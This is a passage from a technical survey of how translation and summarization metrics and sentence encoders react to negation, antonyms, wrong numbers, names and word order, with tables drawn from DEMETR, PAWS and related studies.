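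By that standard, the metrics passed most of the ten fluency tests and eight consistency tests that He et al. ran. One test negated a random share of the sentences ("She went" became "She did not go"). He et al. list no blind spot for negation, and none for BLEURT, which they tried only on translations. They list two for BERTScore: summaries with the end cut off and "summaries" that copy the source article.

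But a metric can pass the negation test while barely reacting to negation, since an average of 0.849 for negated texts against 0.850 for intact ones counts as a pass. BLEU, which treats "not" like any other word, passed all the translation tests. A metric that passes can also behave oddly. When He and colleagues added ten copies of each translation's last four words to its end, BLEURT's average fell from 0.716 to 0.666, but with thirty copies it fell only to 0.689. They acknowledge that passing all their tests doesn't prove a metric has no blind spots.

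### DEMETR and its sensitivity ratio

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) measured how much the scores of 14 translation metrics drop when a translation is changed. They sampled 100 sentences in each of ten languages, from French to Japanese, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected any serious mistakes by hand. A separate human translation of each sentence serves as the reference. They then made one change at a time to the machine translations. The 35 kinds of change range from a missing full stop to a reversed meaning, with a few extreme cases, such as an unrelated sentence, for calibration. Most kinds have about 1,000 examples. Software made many of the changes, and people checked them to make sure the errors were plausible (a wrong month, for instance, had to lie between 1 and 12).

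Karpinska and colleagues' simpler measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the intact translation scores higher than the damaged one. On the errors they class as critical, BLEURT-20 reached 98.8%, BERTScore 98.1% and BLEU 80.3%. BERTScore did far worse in Chen and Eger's test, but that test compared the corrupted sentence's score with that of a paraphrase rather than that of the intact sentence.

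The other measure is the sensitivity ratio. For a reference $r_i$, an intact translation $t_i$ and its damaged version $t'_i$,

$$z_i = \frac{\text{score}(r_i, t_i) - \text{score}(r_i, t'_i)}{\text{score}(r_i, t_i) - \text{score}(r_i, \text{empty})}$$

The numerator of $z_i$ is the drop in score that the error causes. The denominator is the drop from submitting no translation (in practice a single full stop, since most metrics reject an empty text). The ratio for an error type is the average of $z_i$ over all its examples. A ratio of 0 means that the error does not change the score, and 1 means that it lowers the score as much as submitting no translation. A negative ratio means that the error raises the score.

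If a metric gave a good translation 0.80 and a lone full stop 0.20, then with BLEURT-20's ratios a negated version of the translation would score 0.71, a version with an antonym 0.75, and one with a wrong number 0.77. An unrelated sentence would score 0.31.

The table gives the ratios for BLEURT-20, and for the cosine between sentence embeddings from the MPNet encoder, which Anschütz and colleagues added later.

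| Change | Example | BLEURT-20 | MPNet cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated translation | a different sentence | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| All words shuffled | "relatively are most is as they" | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Name replaced | Stephen Colbert → John Oliver | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Last word repeated four times | "penisula penisula penisula penisula" | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Negation | recommended → didn't recommend | 0.15 | 0.14 |
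| Name removed | from Central America → from | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Phrase removed | is in custody pending trial → is pending trial | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Pronoun's gender changed | he → she | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Antonym | pain → pleasure | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | into this country → this into country | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Capitals removed | whole sentence in lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Statement turned into question | This is → Is this | 0.07 | 0.10 |
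| Number replaced | 1979 → 1997 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | closely monitor → monitor | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tense changed | were found → are found | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Comparing rows is safer than comparing columns, because each metric's ratio depends on how low it scores the full stop. Karpinska and colleagues call the ratio a rough estimate. DEMETR also has no human ratings to show what the ratio for a negation should be, and one wrong word in twenty arguably shouldn't lower the score as much as a blank translation. But the order of the rows is hard to defend. BLEURT-20's score falls further when the last word is repeated than when the sentence says the opposite of the reference, and further for missing capitals than for a wrong date.

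An older collection did compare metrics with people. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates, each aimed at one quality, for six text-generation tasks. Dropping small grammatical words, for instance, should lower a fluency score. The survey *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) summarizes their finding that existing metrics were not robust to many simple perturbations and disagreed with the human scores. It also warns that a metric with a narrow range will show small drops for every perturbation. Karpinska and colleagues' ratio largely avoids this problem because it divides each drop by a very large drop on the same metric. They also object that many of the older templates change more than one thing at once and that nobody checked the results by hand.

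### Negation

DEMETR's negations mostly insert "not" beside the main verb, as in a committee that "didn't recommend" a resignation. BERTScore has a ratio of 0.21 on these negations, the highest of the metrics that Karpinska and colleagues tested, while BLEURT-20 has 0.15. BERTScore is older and, unlike BLEURT-20, was not trained on human ratings, but it does slightly better on this error, though ratios should be compared across metrics with caution.

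Anschütz and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Koch and colleagues with the same outcome. Scores fell as word swaps, repetitions and deletions accumulated, but stayed fairly high when the sentence negated the original.

A "not" beside the verb may also be an easy case. Truong and colleagues list other ways to negate "a plane is flying in the clouds", such as "no" or "nobody" ("there is no plane"), a prefix ("the non-flying plane"), or a different word ("the plane is grounded"). The last has no negative marker for a metric to detect, and it overlaps with the next kind of error.

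### Antonyms and reversed sentiment

Replacing a word with its opposite lowers the BLEURT-20 score by 0.09 and the BERTScore by 0.15, less than inserting a "not" does. Opposites have similar vectors, so BERTScore still finds a fairly close match for the wrong word.

Studies of translated social-media posts test the metrics on errors that real systems make. Facebook once apologised after its software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, collected milder cases from Twitter's built-in translator, which translated an Arabic tweet about happiness as "What is this amount of anger, I don't understand!" BERTScore gives this translation 0.85 against a reference that differs only in having "happiness" instead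 of "anger".

A single BERTScore of 0.85 proves little, because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. Comparison with a correct translation is more useful, and Saadany and colleagues make it with Sentence-BERT. The correct translation, "What is all this cheerfulness, I don't understand", rightly scored higher than the angry version, with a cosine of 0.79 against 0.61. They consider the gap of 0.18 too small for opposite emotions, but that judgment is subjective without a set threshold.

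Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, edited one word by hand in each of 100 restaurant reviews, either to reverse the sentiment or to preserve it. On all three metrics in the title, the average scores for the two kinds of edit differed by at most 3 points out of 100. For "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza", BERTScore gave 0.86 when "best" became "worst" and 0.90 when "crusted" became "layer".

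That result is weaker than it looks, because some of the "non-critical" edits also change the meaning. One changes "so horrible to us", said of staff, to "so horrible to him". The sentiment is the same, but the victim is different, so a metric of meaning should give that edit a lower score too.

Among their real tweets, BERTScore gave only 0.52 to an acceptable translation, "My love is like clouds, always fill me with joy", because the reference begins "Sweetie like clouds". A version of the anger tweet ending in "I don't get it!" received 0.89. (That sentence departs further from its reference than the one that scored 0.85, so the two studies probably ran BERTScore with different settings.) BERTScore's mean did fall steadily as sentiment errors got worse in English tweets translated into another language and back. In Arabic and Spanish tweets translated into English, a sentiment error lowered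 the score by about 8 points on average.

Saadany and colleagues also built a deliberately hard set of 400 tweets. In 300 of them, the translation's only error was in the sentiment, and the references kept as much of the faulty translation's wording as possible. People rated how well each translation preserved the sentiment on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest correlation between those ratings and BLEU, METEOR or BERTScore was 0.39.

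Their remedy, SAM, looks up the words that the candidate and reference don't share in a dictionary of 155,000 words with positive or negative scores. With $S_h$ and $S_r$ for the weighted average sentiment of the unmatched words on each side, and $C$ for any metric's score, the corrected score is

$$C \left(1 - \frac{|S_r - S_h|}{2}\right)$$

This improved some metrics' agreement with the human ratings, but it can't help with errors that don't change sentiment. A wrong year carries no sentiment, and swapping a sentence's subject and object leaves no unmatched words.

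### Numbers

Incorrect numbers are among the errors that lower the scores least. In one DEMETR example, the founding date of a Chinese consulate is changed from 1979 to 1997. Similar substitutions lower BLEURT-20 by a ratio of 0.05, BERTScore by 0.044 and the MPNet cosine by 0.01. Across all the learned metrics that Karpinska and colleagues tested, the ratio ranges from 0.0038 to 0.07.

For BERTScore, lowercasing the whole sentence has a ratio of 0.33, and separating the punctuation from the words with spaces has a ratio of 0.26. Neither change affects the meaning, yet each lowers the score at least about six times as much as a false date does. One likely cause of the small drop for false dates is that BERT represents numbers imprecisely. Another is dilution, since a date is a small part of a sentence of 15 to 25 words. Dilution can't be the only cause, because a replaced name is also a small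 part of the sentence, and BLEURT-20's ratio is four times as high for a replaced name as for a false date.

### Names and pronouns

The ratio of 0.20 for a replaced name is BLEURT-20's highest for any critical error in DEMETR. In the example, the talk-show host who interviewed Greta Thunberg changes from Stephen Colbert to John Oliver. This kind of error is easier to detect partly because names often have two or more words. Another possible reason is that translation systems garble names fairly often, so BLEURT's training data may include human ratings that penalize such errors.

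Pronouns fare worse. Turning "he" into "she" has a ratio of 0.10 for BLEURT-20, 0.067 for BERTScore and 0.01 for the MPNet cosine.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, replaced every "woman" with "man" in human captions for a whole test set of 5,000 photographs. They then scored the edited captions against the other captions for the same photographs. BERTScore's average fell from 0.551 to 0.549.

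Replacing "woman" with "man" lowered the average score by only about 0.002, mostly because few captions changed. "Woman" makes up 0.54% of the words, so if a caption has about ten words, roughly one caption in nineteen changed, and each of those lost something like 0.04. A fairer comparison from the same experiment is with "people", which is about as frequent as "woman". Replacing "people" with a meaningless placeholder lowered the average by 0.004, twice as much as naming the wrong kind of person did. Someone who compares two captioning systems by their averages would still not notice that one of them calls every woman a man.

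### Word order and swapped roles

For BLEURT-20, shuffling all the words of a translation has a ratio of 0.46, and swapping two neighbouring words has a ratio of 0.09. These figures are limited evidence of sensitivity to meaning, because the score may fall simply because the grammar is broken. Changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog" would test whether the metric detects a change in who did what to whom when the sentence stays fluent, but DEMETR has no category for such exchanges of subject and object.

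Completely shuffling the words lowers the MPNet cosine only a fifth of the way to the score for a single full stop. Swapping two nouns in an otherwise intact sentence is therefore unlikely to lower it much.

In another test, He and colleagues switched the order of whole sentences within a text. BERTScore passed, but only in the lax sense that its average score fell.

### Modality and hedging

DEMETR doesn't test hedges such as "may" and "probably". The closest changes it tests are to tense, to aspect ("has been unable" to "is being unable"), and from a statement to a question. BLEURT-20's figures for these are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07. BLEURT-20 penalizes the change to a question less than the loss of capitals, even though a question asserts nothing and so no longer supports the inferences the statement did.

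The evidence on hedging itself comes from encoders. Truong and colleagues compared "Global warming is real" with both the "hoax" sentence and "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real". The original MPNet encoder scored the hoax sentence at 0.81 and the other at 0.72, so it rated a flat contradiction as more similar to the claim than a statement of insufficient evidence. Retraining corrected the order, with the insufficient-evidence sentence at 0.58 and the hoax sentence well below it.

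A wider test used altered statements from biomedical papers. Compared with the original statement, a hedged version should ideally score 1, a version that says there is no evidence 0, and a negated version −1. The rank correlation between the cosines and these targets was 0.16 for the original encoder and 0.47 for the retrained one.

The target of 1 for hedged versions is questionable if the score is meant to reflect inference. "The drug reduces mortality" arguably entails "the drug may reduce mortality", but the second sentence clearly does not entail the first, so a summary that drops the "may" makes a claim its source does not. Truong and colleagues treated a hedge as a near-paraphrase, which makes sense for an encoder meant to separate denials from everything else. But a metric built on such an encoder would fail to penalize overclaiming, a common and consequential error in summaries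 of research.

### Omission and truncation

An omission usually leaves a text that the reference still entails, whereas a negation contradicts the reference. BLEURT-20 hardly distinguishes the two. The ratio is 0.15 both for removing a name and for a negation, and between 0.12 and 0.14 for removing a noun, a subject or the main verb. Most of these deletions also break the grammar, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Removing a prepositional phrase usually leaves a fluent sentence, but its ratio of 0.11 is still higher than the 0.09 for an antonym.

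Omission also produced the clearest failure for BERTScore. He et al. used 100 news articles, each with its original summary and ten more by other people. They cut more and more words off the end of the original summaries and scored what was left against the other ten. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose, and F1, the version of the metric that most people report, did not fall.

Invented numbers show how this works. If precision and recall are both 0.60, F1 is 0.60. If truncation lifts precision to 0.66 and lowers recall to 0.55, F1 is

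$$\frac{2 \times 0.66 \times 0.55}{0.66 + 0.55} = 0.60$$

and the loss has vanished. He and colleagues suspect that precision rises because different summaries of an article agree more in their openings than in their endings, so cutting the end removes the words with the poorest matches. Where the two human versions were nearly the same, as in a set of single-sentence translations from German, every metric passed the truncation test.

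They advise reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Using recall alone would be a mistake, because a worse summary can also score higher on it. Submitting the whole article as its summary raised BERTScore's recall from 0.266 to 0.332, while F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065.

### Mistakes that translation systems really made

Inserted errors are clean but artificial. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, used German–English machine translations in which annotators had marked the actual mistakes. Each sentence comes with two correct versions, an independent human translation and a post-edit, which is the machine output corrected by a person. One correct version serves as the reference, and BERTScore gets a case right if it scores the other above the faulty translation. The table shows how often it did so with each reference.

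| Mistake in the machine translation | Independent translation as reference | Post-edit as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |
| Wrong inflection | 100% | 50.0% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong order | 97.0% | 44.4% |

When the independent translation is the reference, the metric has to score the corrected version (the post-edit) above the machine's original output. This is DEMETR's design with real mistakes instead of inserted ones, and BERTScore's accuracy is about the same. When the post-edit is the reference, the metric has to score the independent translation, which is correct but worded differently, above the faulty output. Here BERTScore does no better than chance except on untranslated words. BLEU's accuracy stayed below 50% in the first condition, which is easier, and below 13% in the second.

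Hanna and Bojar also sorted a smaller test suite by linguistic phenomenon. BERTScore was right every time when the faulty translation used the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, an error that usually puts a clearly different word in the sentence. It was right 43% of the time on function words, which are small grammatical words. For the reference "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative was "You're crazy, right?" and one of the faulty ones was "You're crazy, or?" Some categories contain only a handful of examples, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, the low accuracy on function words fits the results for negation, since "not" is also a function word.

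BERTScore looked better on essays by learners of English. Sentences with more uncorrected grammatical errors scored lower, and correct versions always averaged higher than faulty ones, but fully correcting a sentence raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Retraining on negations and what it costs

If the scores miss negation because their training did little to make them sensitive to it, further training should help. Anschütz and colleagues assembled CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them contradictions and half paraphrases. Most of the contradictions pair a Wikipedia claim with its refutation, and some of these refutations use antonyms. About 2,000 come from reviews that a rule-based program negated. The team set a target score of 0 for contradictions and 1 for paraphrases, and added about 9,000 human-rated translations to preserve sensitivity to other errors. They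 trained two models, NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT, and NegMPNet, a version of the MPNet encoder that produces new sentence vectors. The table gives their DEMETR ratios.

| Change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
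| Pronoun's gender changed | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One letter removed | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A negation now lowers the NegBLEURT score nearly as much as an empty text does. This depends heavily on the training data. Without the Wikipedia claims, the ratio of the negation drop to the empty-text drop was only 0.35. Leaving out just 281 samples taken from a benchmark of varied negations lowered it to 0.74.

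NegBLEURT is much less sensitive to shuffled words than BLEURT-20, scoring 0.05 against 0.46. This probably comes from the model it was built on. Anschütz and colleagues started not from BLEURT-20 but from a tiny test version of BLEURT, with vectors of 128 numbers where a standard BERT has 768. In a separate benchmark, neither NegBLEURT nor that small model reacted to swapped words. These figures therefore don't show what the same training would do to BLEURT-20. As it stands, though, NegBLEURT is a poor replacement for BLEURT-20, because a missing letter lowers its score three times as much as a wrong number, and shuffling the words barely lowers it.

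NegMPNet is derived from the encoder beside it in the table, so the two allow a fair before-and-after comparison. Its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. On a large benchmark of embedding tasks, its average score fell from 43.1 to 36.1 for document retrieval but rose from 65.1 to 70.8 for classification. One of the worst losses, from 46.5 to 19.5, was on ArguAna, where the task is to find the counter-argument to a given argument. An encoder that pushes contradictory texts apart should be bad at that. But NegMPNet's score for answering questions about finance also fell by almost half, and that task has little to do with contradiction, so some of the loss came from forgetting what the original encoder had learned.

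Truong and colleagues got better results from the same starting encoder by training it on more varied negations, with prefixes, "no" and opposites as well as "not". On paired queries that differ only by a negation, their encoder ranked the documents correctly 41% of the time and NegMPNet 18%. On requests with an exclusion ("apart from this film, what else has the actor appeared in?"), the original encoder scored 69% and theirs 73%. NegMPNet scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing, because training on one narrow form of negation had damaged its handling of exclusions.

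NegMPNet scored higher on CANNOT's own test pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.56, but it had been trained on the rest of that dataset. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, an encoder trained only on the negations averaged 55.6 over four negation benchmarks, compared with 54.2 for the one trained on both negations and hedged sentences. Adding the hedged sentences did limit the loss on general tasks.

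They also gave the paired queries to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that reads the query and both documents together and names the more relevant one. With no special training, it was right on 74% of the pairs, far above any of the encoders. Llama is a much bigger model, which may explain some of the gap, but the result fits the argument that comparing texts inside one network keeps information that a cosine discards. Llama did less well at rating the similarity of CANNOT's sentence pairs, where its correlation was 0.44, below both retrained encoders. Fine-tuning it on the negated and hedged sentences raised that to 0.61 but lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 8 points.

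The weakness persists in recent applications. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* used a language model to rewrite pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping or changing their meaning. It then tested how well several methods could tell the two kinds of rewrite apart by comparing them with the original regulations, using embeddings from SONAR, a 2023 model. Each method could leave half the cases undecided. A plain cosine search over sentence pairs caught only 75% of the altered passages for which it gave a decision. The paper attributes this to cosine's known difficulty with a negation inside a longer text, although the rewrites also changed much else. Applying cosine to the difference between the two sentences' vectors caught 93%. Both results came from the same embeddings, so the vectors already contained much of the information that the plain search missed.

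## Tests that control for shared wording

A negation usually keeps nearly all the words of a sentence, while a paraphrase usually replaces many of them. Lexical overlap is therefore a confounder in a test that compares the two. Wording and meaning change together, so a bad result doesn't show which one the metric responded to.

*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an early example, compared three small groups of sentence pairs: 11 pairs that experts had rated as nearly equivalent, 13 sentences paired with their negations, and 7 paired with a version in which an antonym reversed the meaning. A good encoder should give the equivalent pairs the highest cosines, but all six encoders gave them the lowest. For the encoder sent2vec, the averages were 0.71 for the equivalent pairs, 0.97 for the negations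 and 0.98 for the antonyms.

But the groups also differed in wording. The equivalent sentences came from separate passages in the literature and shared ideas more than phrasing, while the negated sentence "Rip1 was reported to not interact with rip3" keeps every word of its original. Blagec and colleagues also urged caution, but because the numbers were small.

On ordinary benchmarks, a metric can score well by measuring word overlap. Blagec and colleagues also tested metrics on 100 sentence pairs that experts had rated for similarity. The Jaccard index (the number of distinct words that two sentences share, divided by the number that occur in either) correlated with those ratings at 0.75. The best single encoder reached 0.82, so counting words was enough to achieve most of its correlation. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022)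 reports a similar pattern in paraphrase collections from news and Twitter, where the non-paraphrases share fewer words than the paraphrases do. A metric that measured only wording would score well on such data and very badly on Blagec and colleagues' contradictions, and neither result would show whether it registers meaning.

### Pairs made of the same words

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so word overlap cannot distinguish them. *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not. It covers the exchange of roles, which DEMETR leaves out.

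To make a pair, a program tagged each word of a sentence from Quora or Wikipedia with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then refilled the tagged positions with the sentence's own words, searching for an order that a language model scored as likely. Most of these swaps changed the meaning. To get paraphrases that also moved words around, the team translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

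A BERT classifier trained on ordinary pairs of Quora questions classified 90.5% of such pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the scrambled PAWS pairs. About 31% of the scrambled pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the scrambled pairs to 85.0% without lowering it on the ordinary ones.

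Simpler models learned little from the same examples. A classifier that compared counts of words and word pairs by cosine went from 29.0% to 30.0%. On the Wikipedia pairs, a model that matched static GloVe vectors word by word reached 57.1% after training. Always answering "no" gives about 56%, and BERT reached 90.4%. The GloVe model resembles greedy matching over static embeddings, and its failure confirms that better training data can't make up for ignoring word order. The same model reached 68.6% with contextual vectors.

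These are results for classifiers, though, and BERT here processes both sentences together, as BLEURT does. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, applied the same idea to the metrics themselves. First they fitted a linear regression to each metric's scores,

$$m(x, \hat{x}) = \alpha \cdot \text{sem} + \beta \cdot \text{syn} + \gamma \cdot \text{lex} + \delta \cdot \text{morph} + \epsilon$$

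where sem is a human rating of how well the candidate preserves the reference's meaning, syn compares their grammatical structure, lex is the share of single words in common, and morph compares averaged word vectors adjusted for grammatical form. All variables are in standard deviations, so the weights are comparable. For translations, BERTScore had a weight of 0.61 on overlap and 0.27 on meaning. BLEURT had 0.30 and 0.48, and the Sentence-BERT cosine 0.22 and 0.37.

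The regression probably overstates the role of overlap somewhat. Human ratings of single sentences are noisy and word counts are not, so the regression will attribute part of any real effect of meaning to overlap. But the ranking of the metrics is plausible, and a direct experiment supports it.

Kaster and colleagues tested whether metrics favour a paraphrase of a sentence or a non-paraphrase that shares more words with it. For 1,452 news sentences, they used paraphrases in which professional translators had changed as much wording as possible, and made the non-paraphrases by shuffling the nouns. The paraphrases had an overlap of 0.49 with the original, and the shuffled versions 0.99. The metrics clearly favoured the shuffled versions. On 100 triples from PAWS, where the paraphrases had an overlap of 0.84 and the non-paraphrases 0.94, the metrics slightly favoured the paraphrases.

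The preference weakened and reversed as the gap in wording shrank, as one would expect if wording drove much of it. However, some of the shuffled sentences test inference poorly. For example, "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California" is garbled, but most readers would still recover the right story.

### Synonyms against antonyms

A cleaner comparison changes one word in every pair. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 sentences from Reddit and six altered versions of each: one with a synonym, one with an antonym, one with a random word that fits, one with a typo, and two with a negation added or removed. In "that is why it is illegal", "illegal" becomes "illegitimate" in the synonym version and "legal" in the antonym version. Both versions replace a single word, so overlap can't explain a difference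 between their cosine similarities to the original.

Across 60 encoders, the result depended mainly on the training data. Encoders trained only to match questions with answers were barely sensitive to negation, which makes sense because a negated answer still answers the question. Encoders trained on paraphrases, including NLI data, gave low similarity to negations and antonyms, except for one very small model. A third group was trained on 1.17 billion pairs of every kind, 0.24% of them NLI data. Most of these rated a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a version with a synonym. Encoders trained without labelled pairs were also mostly insensitive to negation. Further training on NLI data lowered their similarity scores for negations and antonyms and raised them for synonyms.

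Averaged GloVe vectors barely changed when a sentence was negated, and changed much more when a synonym replaced a word. Shared wording partly confounds this comparison, since adding "not" keeps every original word and a synonym removes one. Comparing synonyms with antonyms avoids this problem because both replace a word.

Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal any of these differences. Two encoders treated negation in opposite ways despite average scores of 81.07 and 81.12 on the usual similarity tests. Chiang and colleagues gave their pairs no target scores, because whether a negated sentence counts as similar depends on the task. When the task is comparing a candidate with a reference, it is clear enough that a negated sentence should not count as similar.

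### Making overlap favour the wrong candidate

Chen and Eger designed a test that deliberately puts wording and meaning in conflict. A metric must prefer a paraphrase of the reference to a minimal-edit error, as in the opening example of the weak economies, which comes from this test. Some of the paraphrases come from PAWS and its translations into other languages. The team made others by translating references into German and back, and spelled out the numbers in the items that test numbers. The content errors are an added noun, missing words, a negation, and a wrong noun, verb, adjective, number, pronoun or name. Three more kinds of error affect only fluency.

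Their own metric takes an NLI model with no further training and averages its entailment probability $e$ over both directions between reference $x$ and candidate $\hat{x}$:

$$N(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{e(x \to \hat{x}) + e(\hat{x} \to x)}{2}$$

The table shows accuracy on content errors and correlation with human ratings of individual translations. MoverScore resembles BERTScore but finds the best overall matching between the words of the two texts instead of pairing each word separately.

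| Metric | Accuracy on content errors | Segment-level correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 27.2% | 0.38 |
| MoverScore | 46.9% | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 0.71 |
| NLI metric (RoBERTa) | 92.1% | 0.45 |
| NLI metric (DeBERTa) | 92.3% | 0.44 |

Wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the hardest errors for the standard metrics to detect. For an item in which George W. Bush "says he believes in markets", BERTScore gave a faithful paraphrase 0.980 and a copy that calls Bush "she" 0.982, while the NLI metric gave them 0.951 and 0.000. BLEURT scored a text that replaced the country Mali with "Melissa" higher than the faithful paraphrase (0.834 against 0.787). It did the same with a text that raised the deaths from indoor air pollution from 1.3 to 6.9 million a year (0.767 against 0.682). This last result is consistent with BLEURT-20's small penalty for wrong numbers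 in DEMETR.

Chen and Eger chose their formula from 15 combinations, partly by how well each did on the same tests. When they chose the formula again for each dataset using only the other datasets, accuracy fell by 0.7%, so choosing it on the same tests had little effect on the results.

The low correlation with human ratings, barely above that of ROUGE (0.43), is a more serious weakness. It arises partly because the NLI metrics were mostly at chance on typos, scrambled word order and faulty agreement, which human raters penalise. Chen and Eger also suspect the training data, which contain many simple sentences such as "A girl is playing on a piano". An entailment probability that jumps from 0.95 to 0.00 also probably does little to help rank several imperfect translations.

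The trade-off was milder on summaries. The RoBERTa version chose correctly in 90.5% of the items with content errors, compared with 57.4% for BERTScore, and agreed with human ratings about as well as the established metrics.

Mixing the two kinds of metric kept most of the benefit of each. With $M$ for an existing metric, both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a weight $w$,

$$C = w \cdot N + (1 - w) \cdot M$$

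For translation, a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. On average across all combinations, agreement with human ratings rose by 5% to 6% and accuracy on the error test rose by 14% to 16%, or by 20% to 24% when fluency errors were excluded. BERTScore with a weight of 0.2 gained about 4% in correlation and 24% in accuracy. BLEURT's accuracy also improved, but its correlation fell slightly. Combining BERTScore with other standard metrics improved correlation little or not at all and often made it worse at spotting errors, so the NLI model seems to supply information that the other metrics lack.

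### Why an easier comparison gave over 95%

BERTScore rated the correct text above the one with the error for 98% of DEMETR's critical errors and 61% of Chen and Eger's content errors. In DEMETR, the intact translation usually shares at least as many words with the reference as its damaged copy does, so word overlap either helps the metric choose correctly or has no effect. Overlap makes the choice harder in Chen and Eger's test, because the text with the error shares more words with the reference.

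Chen and Eger's further checks support the same conclusion. The metrics were less accurate when the paraphrase differed more from the reference, and the NLI metrics' accuracy changed least. When they put a wrong number and a negation into the same sentence, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points on average. A candidate with two errors is further from the truth, but it also shares fewer words with the reference, which alone would make it easier to reject.

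Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, tested a sentence encoder on real edits. They took Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual correction, most often to a number, and translated one version into German and back. They kept the resulting paraphrase only if it preserved every number and capitalised word, then used the encoder to compare it with both versions. In 98.8% of 3,932 cases, the version that agreed with the paraphrase had the higher cosine. The encoder is evidently sensitive to a changed number. But the two versions are nearly identical, so the changed fact is almost the only thing that can distinguish them, and the paraphrase repeats the correct figure word for word.

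So DEMETR's figure and Chen and Eger's both correctly describe the same metric. Which one matters depends on the candidates the metric has to compare. DEMETR's comparison is close to choosing between two drafts of one translation. Chen and Eger's is more like comparing a system that paraphrases freely with one that copies the usual wording but gets a date wrong.

### Crossing meaning with overlap

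Neither comparison shows how much a score changes with meaning when wording is held fixed. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this by varying meaning and wording separately. Frias paired each original sentence with four kinds of sentence. In an invented example, the original is "Delete the log files after each run."

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
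| Same meaning | Erase the log files after each run. | Once a job finishes, get rid of its records. |
| Opposite meaning | Keep the log files after each run. | Once a job finishes, hold on to its records. |

People tend to produce pairs for only two of these cells, because they deny a sentence by changing a word and restate it by starting afresh. In Frias's material, a natural reversal had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with its original, and a full restatement had about 0.06. PAWS supplies only the high-overlap pairs in the left-hand column. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) sought paraphrases with as little overlap as possible, which belong in the top-right cell.

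Frias built 80 such pairs for two tasks, with ten pairs per cell in each task. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias then computed a cosine for every pair with nine encoder configurations (seven models, two of them run in two ways).

When Frias compared only high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements, as would occur in a natural test set, AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 encoder-task combinations and at most 0.040 in the rest. A value of 0.000 means that every reversal scored above every restatement. Taken at face value, this would mean that the encoders rate opposite meanings as more similar than equivalent ones.

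The inversion came from the choice of pairs. When the test used all four cells and compared only pairs with similar overlap, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.815, with a median of about 0.73. The best two did better on the central comparison, between a complete reversal and a paraphrase with the same high overlap, reaching 0.90 on hypotheses and 0.79 to 0.82 on instructions.

Wording still had by far the stronger effect. The cosines separated high from low overlap almost perfectly in all nine configurations, with an AUROC of at least 0.975, partly because Frias had set the two levels far apart. Within each level, where overlap varied much less, the cosines still separated more similar from less similar wordings, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.93.

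Differences in word overlap also confounded one of Frias's own early results. In all 180 cases, a reversal moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than a restatement did, and Frias at first took this for a main result. But the restatements had changed more words. With overlap held fixed, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

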